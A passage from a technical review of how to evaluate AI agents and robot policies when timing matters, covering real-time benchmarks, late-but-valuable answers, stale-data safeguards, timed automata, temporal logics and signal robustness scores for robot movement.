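The verifier matched the human label on 98% of 450 rollouts, and 99% of the rollouts it passed were correct. A language model judging without the other checks matched the label on 72%, and only 53% of the rollouts it passed were correct. The verifier's main weakness is that it accepts only one set of write actions, so a message that reaches the right person through the wrong one of two messaging apps counts as a failure.

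### More thinking, fewer tasks on time

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on Gaia2's Time scenarios and, for comparison, on its Execution scenarios, which require a series of write actions but rarely depend on speed.

| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 |
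| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 0.8 |

The three settings of GPT-5 rank in opposite order in the two columns. Froger and colleagues also ran the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which generating text took no simulated time. Without that delay, GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%, which reversed their ranking.

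GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the attempts in instant mode, so thinking time was not the only obstacle. Part of the reason may be that the software around the models made one call at a time, while some scenarios require several actions at once within a short time window.

These models date from 2025. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) has since run 25 of the Time scenarios and 25 others with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, seven times each on three software platforms, including the original. Two runs of a scenario on different platforms disagreed about as often as two runs on the same one. This suggests that results from tests with a running clock can carry over to another implementation. The best evidence on how thinking time hurts newer models' performance comes from games and simulated disasters.

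### What a running clock costs newer models

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play the same shooting games turn by turn and in real time. In the cooperative game, four characters, each controlled by its own copy of the model, collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. In the turn-based version, the game waits at every step until all four copies have answered. In the real-time version, it moves on every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a character whose copy hasn't answered yet does nothing. The researchers turned off the models' thinking modes. Scores run from 0 to 1.

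| Player | Median response time | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based program | 0.00 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited, but it fell behind the much smaller Qwen model when the game didn't wait. Across all the games, the share of Gemini's shots that hit a target dropped from 82% to 23%, and turrets that had locked onto its character hit it 89% of the time, up from 31%.

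Outdated aim explains only part of this loss. An action in ROAR lasts for one step, and at 40 milliseconds per step, Gemini's median response time spans 81 steps. Its character therefore stands idle for about 80 steps between actions, whereas in the turn-based game it acts in every step. A robot that continued its last movement while waiting for the model's next action might lose less, or it might crash.

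Scores in competitive games are harder to interpret. When all players faced the 40-millisecond clock, the small model Gemma-4 E4B's score rose from 0.07 to 0.11 in the last-survivor game. The delay had weakened its stronger opponents, so it probably hadn't become a better player.

A similar reversal appears in HAZARD, a benchmark in which an agent must rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. Each object is worth 5 points or 1. Damage halves the value and destruction reduces it to zero, and the score is the share of the total value that the agent saves. The original simulator waits for the model. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, made it advance after each decision by

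frames = ⌈thinking time in seconds × 30⌉

because the simulator shows 30 frames per second. The agent stands still in the meantime while the fire spreads. A fire episode lasts at most 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 13.05 seconds per decision on average, used up 392 frames each time and managed about four actions per episode.

| Agent | Response time | Fire, simulator waits | Fire, clock runs | Average loss over fire, flood and wind |
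|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.00 s | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 5.46 s | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 s | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.83 s | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 s | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

In the fire scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent when the simulator waited for a response, but the worst of these seven when the clock kept running. With the clock running, GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, came first, and GPT-5 did no better than a rule-based program.

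The exact losses depend on the set-up, since some of the models ran on remote servers whose speed varies. Some of the loss can be avoided. Zheng, Mao and colleagues built an agent that follows a list of targets prepared in advance while a language model reviews its actions in the background. With the clock running, it saved an average of 44% of the value across the three kinds of disaster, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5, the best of the language models on their own.

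### Speed and quality do not simply multiply

Measuring a model's answer quality and speed separately can give a wrong estimate of how well it performs under a running clock, because the answers that arrive late may be the valuable ones. If a model's answers are worth 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.1 per decision. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that this estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

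Their test case is a simulated laboratory in which a model accepts or rejects a sample after seeing some measurements. If the answer is late, the software rejects the sample. An answer's value is its expected gain over rejection, so a prompt "reject" is worth nothing extra. Let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, and v_on and v_late the average values of on-time and late answers. If every answer is well-formed, multiplying the on-time share by the average value overestimates what the model delivers by

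t · (1 − t) · (v_late − v_on)

The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable, or if all answers fall on the same side of the deadline.

Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 such decisions with its thinking mode on, and the researchers compared the recorded arrival times with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. About 45% of the answers were on time, and these were worth 0.051 on average, compared with 0.251 for the late ones. Multiplying the on-time share by the average value of all answers predicts a value of 0.073 per decision, but the actual value, counting only on-time answers, was 0.023. When the researchers made the prediction separately for groups of similar decisions, it was still about twice the true value. Of the on-time answers, 96.1% involved no thinking, whereas answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of one) were worth 0.526 on average and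 never met the deadline.

In another experiment, with 600 decisions, the advantage of thinking over Haiku's fast mode fell from 0.123 with a 60-second deadline to 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline. In the 1,200 recorded decisions, the fast mode did better at 2.1 seconds. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that the simple product overestimates the value of thinking, but did not confirm that the fast mode was better.

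The choice between models also depended on the deadline. On a set of decisions weighted toward difficult ones, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking would have scored 0.454 per decision if late answers had counted, but it scored 0.047 with a 2.1-second deadline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking scored 0.284 with the same deadline, more than any other configuration. Opus took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones, where its help mattered most.

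These are artificial decisions that a formula can solve exactly, and all the hosted models came from one company. Still, the mechanism applies wherever hard cases take longer. The trace may contain the correct call "accept" even though the laboratory received it too late and rejected the sample. Scoring the calls the model issued would then give credit for a decision that never took effect.

### Should the server's speed count?

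A model's response time depends partly on the computer that runs it. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates working days in an organisation, criticises Gaia2 on the grounds that if generation uses up simulated time, the score depends on the model's serving setup. By default, CoworkerBench instead advances the simulated clock by a fixed amount for each model turn. Two models that make the same calls then go through the same simulated day, however fast their servers are. An agent can still miss deadlines by making too many calls.

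A clock that is fair in this way depends only on the sequence of calls, so it can't help distinguish two rollouts with the same sequence, and slow thinking becomes invisible again. Assigning each call a fixed time makes sense for comparing the decisions of two models. Someone choosing a complete system for a farm or a laboratory needs the time measured under the load the server will really have.

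### Acting on information that has changed

Even a fast model can act on outdated information, because the information can change between reading and acting. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two independent processes acts first. For example, two clerks can each follow the correct procedure and still sell the same seat if both check that it is free before either sells it.

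In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 ordinary tasks from banking, travel, office work and workplace messaging, each requiring at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. How often the data changes depends on how many other people and programs use it. In the messaging tasks, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Merging the two calls into a single tool reduced it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

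An action sequence can show that the agent ran the check before acting, as the reference path requires, but not whether the result was still true when the agent acted. To determine that, the evaluator needs to know what changed between the check and the action, and whether the change mattered.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a stored copy of a dataset. An agent reads version 17 of the copy's record, which shows that the copy passed validation, and decides to release the copy for use. The record changes to version 18 before the release. The agent's information is equally old whatever changed, but the release is still correct if the update only added an audit entry, and incorrect if the copy has since failed validation.

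The researchers compared three safeguards for sixteen operations of this kind on a real database. The strictest blocks an action if anything has changed since the agent read the data. The second blocks it if the particular record has a new version. The third ignores versions and rechecks whether the conditions for the action hold at the moment of writing.

| Safeguard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
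|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Record has a new version | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three safeguards let a harmful action through in 3,520 trials. The first two percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a safeguard would block a harmless action in practice. The third safeguard needs a complete list of conditions. When the researchers added five hazards that the list didn't cover, all five got past it.

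An evaluator who inspects finished rollouts faces the same choice. Counting every action on changed data as an error would mark many correct rollouts as wrong. Checking the conditions again is fairer, but it works only if the trace records the state of the data at the moment of the action.

The software, rather than the model, should also record what the agent has read. Phi-4-mini, one of the small models in the study, gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposed actions. When the version check relied on the numbers the models supplied, 4.9% of decisions across three models ended in a harmful write, compared with none when it used the software's own record of each reading.

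## How can time be added to the sequence?

The simplest way to add time is to put one more symbol into the alphabet, a "tick" that a clock inserts at regular intervals. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, describe this method before they introduce a stronger one. Between two events, the sequence gets as many ticks as a digital clock has advanced. With a tick every ten seconds, a rover that begins to water at second 38 and writes its log at second 65 produces

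open_valve → water → tick → tick → tick → log

A sequence with ticks is still an ordinary sequence, so finite automata and edit distances work as before. The ticks show when an action comes much too early or too late. If the fertilizer needs ten minutes to soak in, a correct rollout has about 60 ticks between fertilizing and watering, and one that waits two minutes has about 12.

Ticks every 10 seconds measure time only roughly. A 12-second delay contains two ticks if it runs from second 9 to second 21, and a 29-second delay also contains two if it starts just after a tick. Shorter intervals are more precise but lengthen the sequence, so the slow rover's forty minutes become 2,400 one-second ticks. CORE's condensation would delete all of these ticks unless the automaton had separate states to count them.

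Ticks that remain after condensation distort the edit distance, which counts a one-second difference as much as a missing or extra call. If the reference path has the rover's six calls and 25 one-second ticks during the watering, a rover that omits the scan gets a Path-Correctness of 0.968. One that scans properly but waters for five seconds longer gets 0.861.

### Duration bands

An evaluator can instead sort durations into bands and give each band its own symbol, such as water_short for less than 20 seconds, water_normal for 20 to 30 seconds and water_long for anything more. The sequence stays the same length, and the slow rover's call counts as one substitution. The evaluator can also band the wait before each call to show which actions came early or late. But 31 seconds and 40 minutes still get the same symbol, and every extra band enlarges the alphabet.

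Bands for single steps can also miss a delay that builds up over several steps. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives an example in which three events follow an initial one. The delays before them are 1.5, 2.6 and 1.5 time units in a good trace, and 1.2, 2.6 and 1.5 in a bad one. Bands one unit wide, with boundaries at whole numbers, give the two traces the same symbols. But the first two delays add up to 4.1 in the good trace and 3.8 in the bad one, so testing whether their sum exceeds 4 distinguishes the traces.

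Their software finds such boundaries in traces marked good or bad, and adds each test to the alphabet as a new true-or-false label. A learning program that ignores time can then search for a rule over the larger alphabet. Ho and colleagues proved that their method finds a rule separating the good traces from the bad whenever a timed automaton, the model described below, could separate them. A rule that fits the recorded traces may still fail on new ones.

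### Start and end symbols

Neither ticks nor bands show which of two overlapping calls finished first. For that, each call needs one symbol for its start and another for its end. The agent that waters while the pump is still filling the tank then produces

fill_start → water_start → fill_end → water_end

An automaton that allows water_start only after fill_end rejects this sequence. The fill_end symbol must mark when the tank is full, not the pump's early reply, so the evaluator needs a report from the pump or the tank.

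Researchers in temporal planning, which computes plans from actions that take time and may overlap, also split actions this way. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, represent an action by a start event, an end event, limits on its duration and conditions that must hold throughout. In their running example, someone mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. If the match goes out before the mending is finished, the plan is invalid.

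The same idea can show when an agent acted on outdated information, if the environment logs its own events. If a symbol for "another rover emptied the tank" appears between the agent's reading and its watering, the reading was out of date by the time the agent watered. Without times, though, start and end symbols don't show how long anything took.

### Timestamps and clocks

The strongest of these extensions attaches a time to every symbol. A timed sequence is a list (a₁, t₁), (a₂, t₂), …, (aₙ, tₙ), where tᵢ is the time at which symbol aᵢ occurred and the times never decrease. Alur and Dill call this a timed word and use infinite ones because they had in mind systems that run indefinitely. *Event-clock automata* (Alur, Fix and Henzinger, 1999) uses finite timed words, which suit finished rollouts.

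A timed automaton is a finite automaton with a finite set of clocks, which work like stopwatches. All clocks start at 0 and advance at the same rate. Each transition has a symbol and two optional additions:

- A guard is a condition on the clocks, such as x ≤ 30. The automaton can take the transition only if the guard holds when the symbol arrives.
- A reset sets one or more clocks back to 0 as the automaton takes the transition.

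Suppose the rover should water for 20 to 30 seconds. The evaluator splits "water" into water_start and water_end, resets clock x at water_start, and puts the guard 20 ≤ x ≤ 30 on water_end. Two rollouts have the same untimed sequence:

unlock_safety → move → scan → open_valve → water_start → water_end → log

In both rollouts, water_start occurs at second 38. In the first, water_end occurs at second 63, when x is 25, so the guard holds and the automaton moves to "watered". In the second, water_end occurs at second 93, when x is 55, so the guard fails, no transition is available, and the automaton rejects the rollout.

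Under CORE's rule for undefined transitions, the automaton would stay in the state "watering", and the log entry that follows would also count as harmful. The evaluator can avoid this by adding two transitions for water_end, one with the guard x > 30 that leads to a state "watered too long" and one with the guard x < 20 for watering that stops too soon. The log entry can then follow from any of the three states, and the state reached shows what went wrong.

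Overlapping delays need separate clocks. If the scan must be no more than 90 seconds old when the water stops, a second clock y starts at the scan and keeps running while x measures the watering. With the scan at second 31, y reaches 32 seconds in the first rollout and 62 in the second, so both are within the limit.

Guards compare clocks only with fixed numbers, so an automaton can't require the agent to wait twice as long as the previous command took. Alur and Dill showed that if guards could add clock values, it would be impossible to decide in general whether an automaton accepts any sequence at all. Using start and end symbols sometimes avoids this limitation. If the trace records when a Kubernetes command finished, a guard can require the agent's check to follow within ten seconds.

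The table shows which of the five timing failures each extension can detect.

| Failure | Ticks | Duration bands | Start and end symbols | Timestamps on start and end symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action too late | Roughly | If bands cover waits | No | Yes |
| Action too early | Roughly | If bands cover waits | If the awaited event has a symbol | Yes |
| Call too long | Roughly, if another symbol follows at once | Yes | No | Yes |
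| Outdated information | Age only, roughly | Age only, if bands cover waits | If the change has a symbol | Age; also the change, if it has a symbol |
| Overlapping calls finish in the wrong order | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A limit on how old information can be is only a substitute for checking whether the information is still true. Timestamps also don't record how evenly the water flowed between start and end, because that requires measuring the flow continuously.

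### A deadline as a formula

For many requirements, a formula is shorter than an automaton. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to these operators. For example, the rule that the rover must log every watering within 60 seconds is

G (water_end → F[0,60] log)

A rover that writes its log an hour later satisfies the rule without the interval but violates the one with it.

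The interval also matters for software that checks an agent while it runs. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, compare the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" with a version that requires the grant within 5 time units. If the system may run forever, no monitor can settle the first rule, because a missing grant may still arrive and a new request may still go unanswered. With the limit, a violation is certain once 5 time units have passed after a request without a grant.

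Both rules are either met or broken in a finished rollout, but the evaluator must decide how to treat a rollout that ends ten seconds after the watering without a log entry. The formula is false if read literally, although the rover still had 50 seconds left to make the entry.

### What should a late action cost?

A guard gives the same verdict on a rover that waters for 31 seconds and one that waters for forty minutes. An edit distance can grade them if it charges for lateness. Suppose a symbol in the rollout matches one in the reference but comes e seconds outside its permitted window. The evaluator can charge

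cost = min(1, e / r)

edits for the pair, where r is the number of seconds that costs as much as one missing call. The table puts this cost into the Path-Correctness formula for the rover's seven symbols, with a permitted watering time of 20 to 30 seconds.

| Rollout | r = 10 s | r = 60 s | r = 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters for 25 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waters for 32 seconds | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
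| Waters for 55 seconds | 0.867 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| Waters for 40 minutes | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Waters for 25 seconds, omits log | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

With any of these rates, a near miss is penalized less than a missing call, but the evaluator has to choose the rate. At 10 seconds per edit, watering for 55 seconds is as bad as making a wrong call, while at 300 seconds per edit it hardly matters. The right value depends on what a second of delay does to the plant, and neither the trace nor the automaton contains that information. Gaia2 avoids choosing a rate by failing everything outside its tolerance windows.

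*Edit Distance for Timed Automata* (Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Majumdar, 2013) defines distance as a pair of numbers, the number of edits and the largest difference between matching timestamps. The second number only breaks ties in the first, so a rover that waters two days late ranks above one that waters on time but omits the log entry. Using the largest difference instead of the sum avoids counting a single delay repeatedly when it shifts every later timestamp.

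*Testing Membership for Timed Automata* (2019) puts time and edits on one scale by setting the weight of deleting a symbol equal to the time attached to it. Changing (a, 10) to (a, 13) counts as 3, and changing (a, 10) to (b, 10) counts as 20, since it means deleting one symbol and inserting the other. If the numbers are the durations of the steps, omitting a two-second scan counts as 2, less than watering for three seconds too long. This scale is poorly suited to safety checks, which may matter a great deal and take almost no time.

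### What a computer can and cannot decide about timed rules

Checking one finished rollout against a deterministic timed automaton is easy because the automaton has at most one run over a given timed sequence. It has one start state, and if two transitions leave the same state with the same symbol, their guards can't both hold. The checker therefore reads the symbols once, from left to right, and updates the clocks as it goes.

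Questions about all possible rollouts are harder. Alur and Dill studied three of them:

- **Emptiness** asks whether an automaton accepts no timed sequence at all. An evaluator would want to know this in order to find rules that contradict each other. An algorithm can decide it for every timed automaton.
- **Universality** asks whether an automaton accepts every timed sequence, in which case the rule excludes nothing.
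- **Inclusion** asks whether one automaton accepts everything that another accepts. An evaluator who has revised a timing rule might ask this to make sure that the new version doesn't reject rollouts that the old one passed.

Universality and inclusion are undecidable for timed automata in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Both are decidable for deterministic timed automata. For inclusion, only the automaton that is supposed to accept everything the other accepts has to be deterministic. Even then, both problems are PSPACE-complete. They can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the automata, but known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case.

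Unlike ordinary finite automata, some timed automata have no deterministic equivalent, as one of Alur and Dill's examples shows. To check whether any two sensor readings are exactly 60 seconds apart, a nondeterministic automaton can guess which reading is the first of the pair and reset a clock there. A deterministic automaton would have to time every reading from the past minute, and no fixed number of clocks is enough if the number of readings is unlimited. Once a rollout is finished, however, a short program can compare the timestamps of every pair.

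The limits therefore affect an evaluator who wants to prove that two sets of rules are equivalent, but hardly affect one who only wants a pass or fail for each recorded rollout. One partial remedy is to tolerate small timing errors. *On the Distance between Timed Automata* (2019) replaces the automata with deterministic versions in discrete time, and inclusion becomes decidable if sequences arbitrarily close to acceptable ones also count as acceptable.

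Computing distances has similar limits. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that their distance between two timed sequences is computable in polynomial time, so comparing a rollout with a short list of timed reference paths takes little computation. Finding the distance from a rollout to the nearest sequence that a timed automaton accepts is PSPACE-complete. No algorithm exists for the distance between two timed automata, although an approximate version of the problem is decidable.

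### What event-clock automata recover

Alur, Fix and Henzinger avoided most of these problems by taking away the automaton's control over its clocks. In an event-clock automaton, every symbol a has one clock that gives the time since the last a and another that gives the time until the next a. The timed sequence alone determines the clocks' values, so they are the same in every run over that sequence.

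As a result, every event-clock automaton has a deterministic equivalent, though it may have exponentially more states. Universality and inclusion are decidable, and inclusion is again PSPACE-complete. The rover's watering rule fits this form directly, because x is the time since the last water_start. The two rules that the paper gives as typical of real-time systems also fit. One requires a response within 3 seconds of every request, and the other requires at least 5 seconds between requests.

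Suppose the rover may scan several times, and watering must start within 90 seconds of the first scan. A clock that measures the time since the last scan restarts at every scan, so it can't be used to time the watering from the first one. Instead, the automaton can check the time until the next water_start when the first scan happens. A clock that measures the time to a future event is awkward during a live run, but it causes no difficulty in a finished trace, where the next water_start is already recorded.

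### What "temporal" means in current work on agents

Recent work on language-model agents often uses the word "temporal" for rules about order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines temporal safety policies as requirements on the order of an agent's actions. Under one such rule, an agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks each call against these rules while the model generates it. On retail and airline tasks, it raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The identification rule sets no time limit, so an agent could still look up the order five hours after identifying the customer.

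*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also covers history and counts, with rules such as "at most two transfers". Its system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a finite automaton that can block calls during a rollout or score a finished one. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven domains, the share of forbidden requests that the agent didn't carry out rose from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 91% to 90%. The operator "next" in these rules refers to the agent's next action, whether it comes a second or a day later.

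Rules that count steps specify more than order, but they don't measure elapsed time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives the example of an alarm that must go off within k steps. Such a limit catches an agent that makes too many calls, but not one that makes a single very slow call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and states without timestamps, and a safety property as a formula in one of three logics that have no clocks.

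ContrAgent offers one way to limit elapsed time, a function called Since(a) that is listed in an appendix. It gives the time since event a, as one of the two clocks in an event-clock automaton does. A rule could use it to forbid watering if the last scan is more than 90 seconds old. Xiao and colleagues describe it as an addition to the software outside their formal model, and they didn't use it in their experiments.

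Since(a) would work better for late actions than for missing ones. ContrAgent evaluates its rules only when an event occurs, so if the rover waters a plant and then does nothing, the rule isn't checked when the 60 seconds allowed for the log entry run out. An evaluator who scores the finished trace can still find the violation if the trace records when both the last call and the rollout ended.

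## What does a sequence miss about continuous movement, and what can measure it?

A symbol such as "pick" or "move" names a movement without describing it. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and its software records the torque at each joint 20 times a second. If the arm takes ten seconds to pick up a bowl, the software records 1,400 numbers, each of which can vary continuously. Infinitely many movements share the symbol pick(bowl), including a gentle pick and one that dents the bowl. The rough rover, whose arm jolted and cracked a stem, got a perfect Path-Correctness score because its action sequence didn't record how the arm moved.

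Two programs often control a robot together. A language model may choose the call pick(bowl), and a second program carries it out by sending motor commands many times a second. If the second program chooses those commands from camera images and other sensor readings, roboticists call it a policy. Most experiments on the quality of movement test a policy alone, without an agent that calls tools. They usually compare it with the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. The success rate, like the symbol "pick", doesn't record how the robot moved, so these experiments also show what such a symbol can leave out.

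If the symbol includes the details of a movement and arguments must match exactly, the opposite problem arises. The size of an error makes no difference, as with the wrong dose of water. If the reference path contains move(3.000), for a plant three metres along the row, a rover that calls move(3.001) gets the same Path-Correctness as one that calls move(4.000). The automaton has no transition for either call, so the four calls that follow also count as harmful, and an error of one millimetre leads to a harmful-call rate of 5/6.

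Two symbols are either identical or different, whereas two movements can be more or less alike. Measuring movement therefore requires numbers.

### From readings to a margin

A signal is a quantity with a value at every moment, such as the position of a gripper, the force on a finger or the flow through a valve. Software samples it at regular steps, so the trace contains a list of readings. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on signals. Like metric temporal logic, it has the operators "always" and "eventually" with time limits, but its basic statements are inequalities between measured values.

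Each basic statement has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the values of all signals at one moment. A flow limit of 2.0 litres a minute becomes 2.0 − flow ≥ 0. Every formula built from such statements has a true-or-false meaning and a numerical one, called the robustness score:

| Formula | True if | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the inequality holds now | f(x) |
| not φ | φ is false | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
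| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | φ is true at every moment in the time window | the minimum over the window |
| at some time φ | φ is true at one or more moments in the window | the maximum over the window |

The score is positive if the rollout meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, and the size of the score is the margin.

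Suppose the flow must never exceed 2.0 litres a minute but must reach 1.5 at some point, because a weaker flow wouldn't soak into the soil. The table gives the scores for three waterings that share the symbol "water".

| Flow readings | Never above 2.0 | Reaches 1.5 at some time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.8, 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.2, 2.4, 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

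For the upper limit, the margins in the first watering are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so the minimum is 0.1. The second watering stays 0.7 below the limit but never reaches a useful flow. The third peaks at 2.4, which is 0.4 above the limit.

### What margins show behind a success rate

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) used robustness scores to re-examine simulated rollouts that benchmarks mark as successes or failures. Its software lists the signals that a simulator provides, checks the evaluator's formulas against them, and computes the scores while the robot moves. The operators in these formulas apply to the past, so "always" over one second means that a condition has held throughout the past second.

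The tests covered four policies on LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and three policies on a bowl-stacking task from another benchmark, RoboDojo. The goal formulas copied the benchmarks' own success conditions.

In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. Of the two policies tested, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 46 of 50 rollouts and OpenVLA in 26. VLA-Adapter's narrowest success had a margin of 0.056 mm, while OpenVLA's narrowest failure missed by 14.9 mm, less than the width of the pudding. In both, the pudding ended up just inside the basket, away from the middle. The same two labels also covered a success with a margin of 57.9 mm and a failure, scored at −448.5 mm, in which the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead.

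An evaluator can use scores close to zero to choose which recordings to watch. In another task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark required each mug's centre to be less than 30 mm horizontally from the plate's centre. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 rollouts and the policy π0.5 in 45. In all five failures, π0.5 missed the threshold by at most 4 mm, and the recordings showed both mugs resting on their plates. Both policies therefore did what the plain-language instruction asked in all 50 rollouts.

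The bowl-stacking task shows how scoring each requirement separately can explain a failure. The three bowls had to be upright and stacked, and both arms had to return to within 15 cm and 20 degrees of their starting poses. π0.5 succeeded on 19 of 25 starting layouts, StarVLA PI-v3 on 13 and MolmoAct2 on 11. All six of π0.5's failures scored 15 points out of 100. In one, the bowls were stacked but the arms hadn't returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four failed both requirements.

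Even a rollout that meets every requirement may do so only for a moment. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 rollouts of the two-mug task that the benchmark had counted as successes for the policy OpenVLA-OFT. They reproduced each one exactly up to the first success, then let the policy act for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 rollouts. In one rollout, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it back up by 26.5 mm.

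The other 31 rollouts weren't necessarily failures. The robot may have been adjusting a mug that it would have put down properly two seconds later. But the benchmark stops at the first success, so its records can't show whether it would have. An action sequence that ended with "place" wouldn't show this either.

The last case concerns contact force, which wasn't part of the goal. The robot had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts and π0.5 in all 50. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then applied a 140-newton limit on contact force, following a technical specification for robots that work near people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded the limit in 42 of its successful rollouts and π0.5 in 47, always while the robot's finger pressed the stove's button.

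Most of these violations were brief, so the researchers tried a second requirement. The force had to stay below 280 newtons, and any force above 140 had to fall below it again within half a second:

(force < 280) and at some time in the past 0.5 s (force < 140)

This reduced the violations to 15 for OpenVLA-OFT and 12 for π0.5. Sustained presses caused 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's violations and 9 of π0.5's, and single-step spikes above 280 newtons caused the rest. The share of successful rollouts with a violation fell from 86% to 31% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94% to 24% for π0.5, although the robots' behaviour was the same under both formulas. A robustness score is meaningful only if its limit suits the task, and a limit chosen for contact with people may be too strict for pressing a button.

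### Measuring smoothness without a limit

For some faults, such as a shaking arm, the evaluator may not know a sensible limit in advance. A common alternative is to measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It is the third derivative of position with respect to time. If x₁, x₂ and so on are positions sampled at intervals of Δt seconds, the jerk at step t is approximately

jerkₜ = ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / (Δt)³

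where the bars denote the length of the vector. Averaging over all steps gives one number for the rollout. An arm that moves steadily through 0, 10, 20 and 30 mm has a jerk of 0. If the last position is 31 mm and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the jerk is 1 m/s³. With samples 0.05 seconds apart, the same extra millimetre gives 8 m/s³. Small measurement errors can therefore have a large effect, and jerk values from different sampling rates aren't directly comparable.

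*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) recorded jerk along with path length, collisions, slips and other measures for eight simulated two-arm tasks. It tested six versions of five kinds of policy. The table compares two of them, π0.5 and ACT, on tasks where their success rates were too close to separate statistically.

| Task | Policy | Success rate | Average jerk of the hands | Path length |
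|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a box | π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 m/s³ | 4.6 m |
| Pack a box | ACT | 48% | 6.8 m/s³ | 1.7 m |
| Lift a tray | π0.5 | 32% | 31.3 m/s³ | 4.8 m |
| Lift a tray | ACT | 26% | 6.1 m/s³ | 1.4 m |

ACT's jerk was four to five times lower. Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. One policy stacked blocks successfully in 4% of attempts and averaged 23.6 collisions between the robot's own parts per attempt, while another succeeded in 6% and averaged 2.0.

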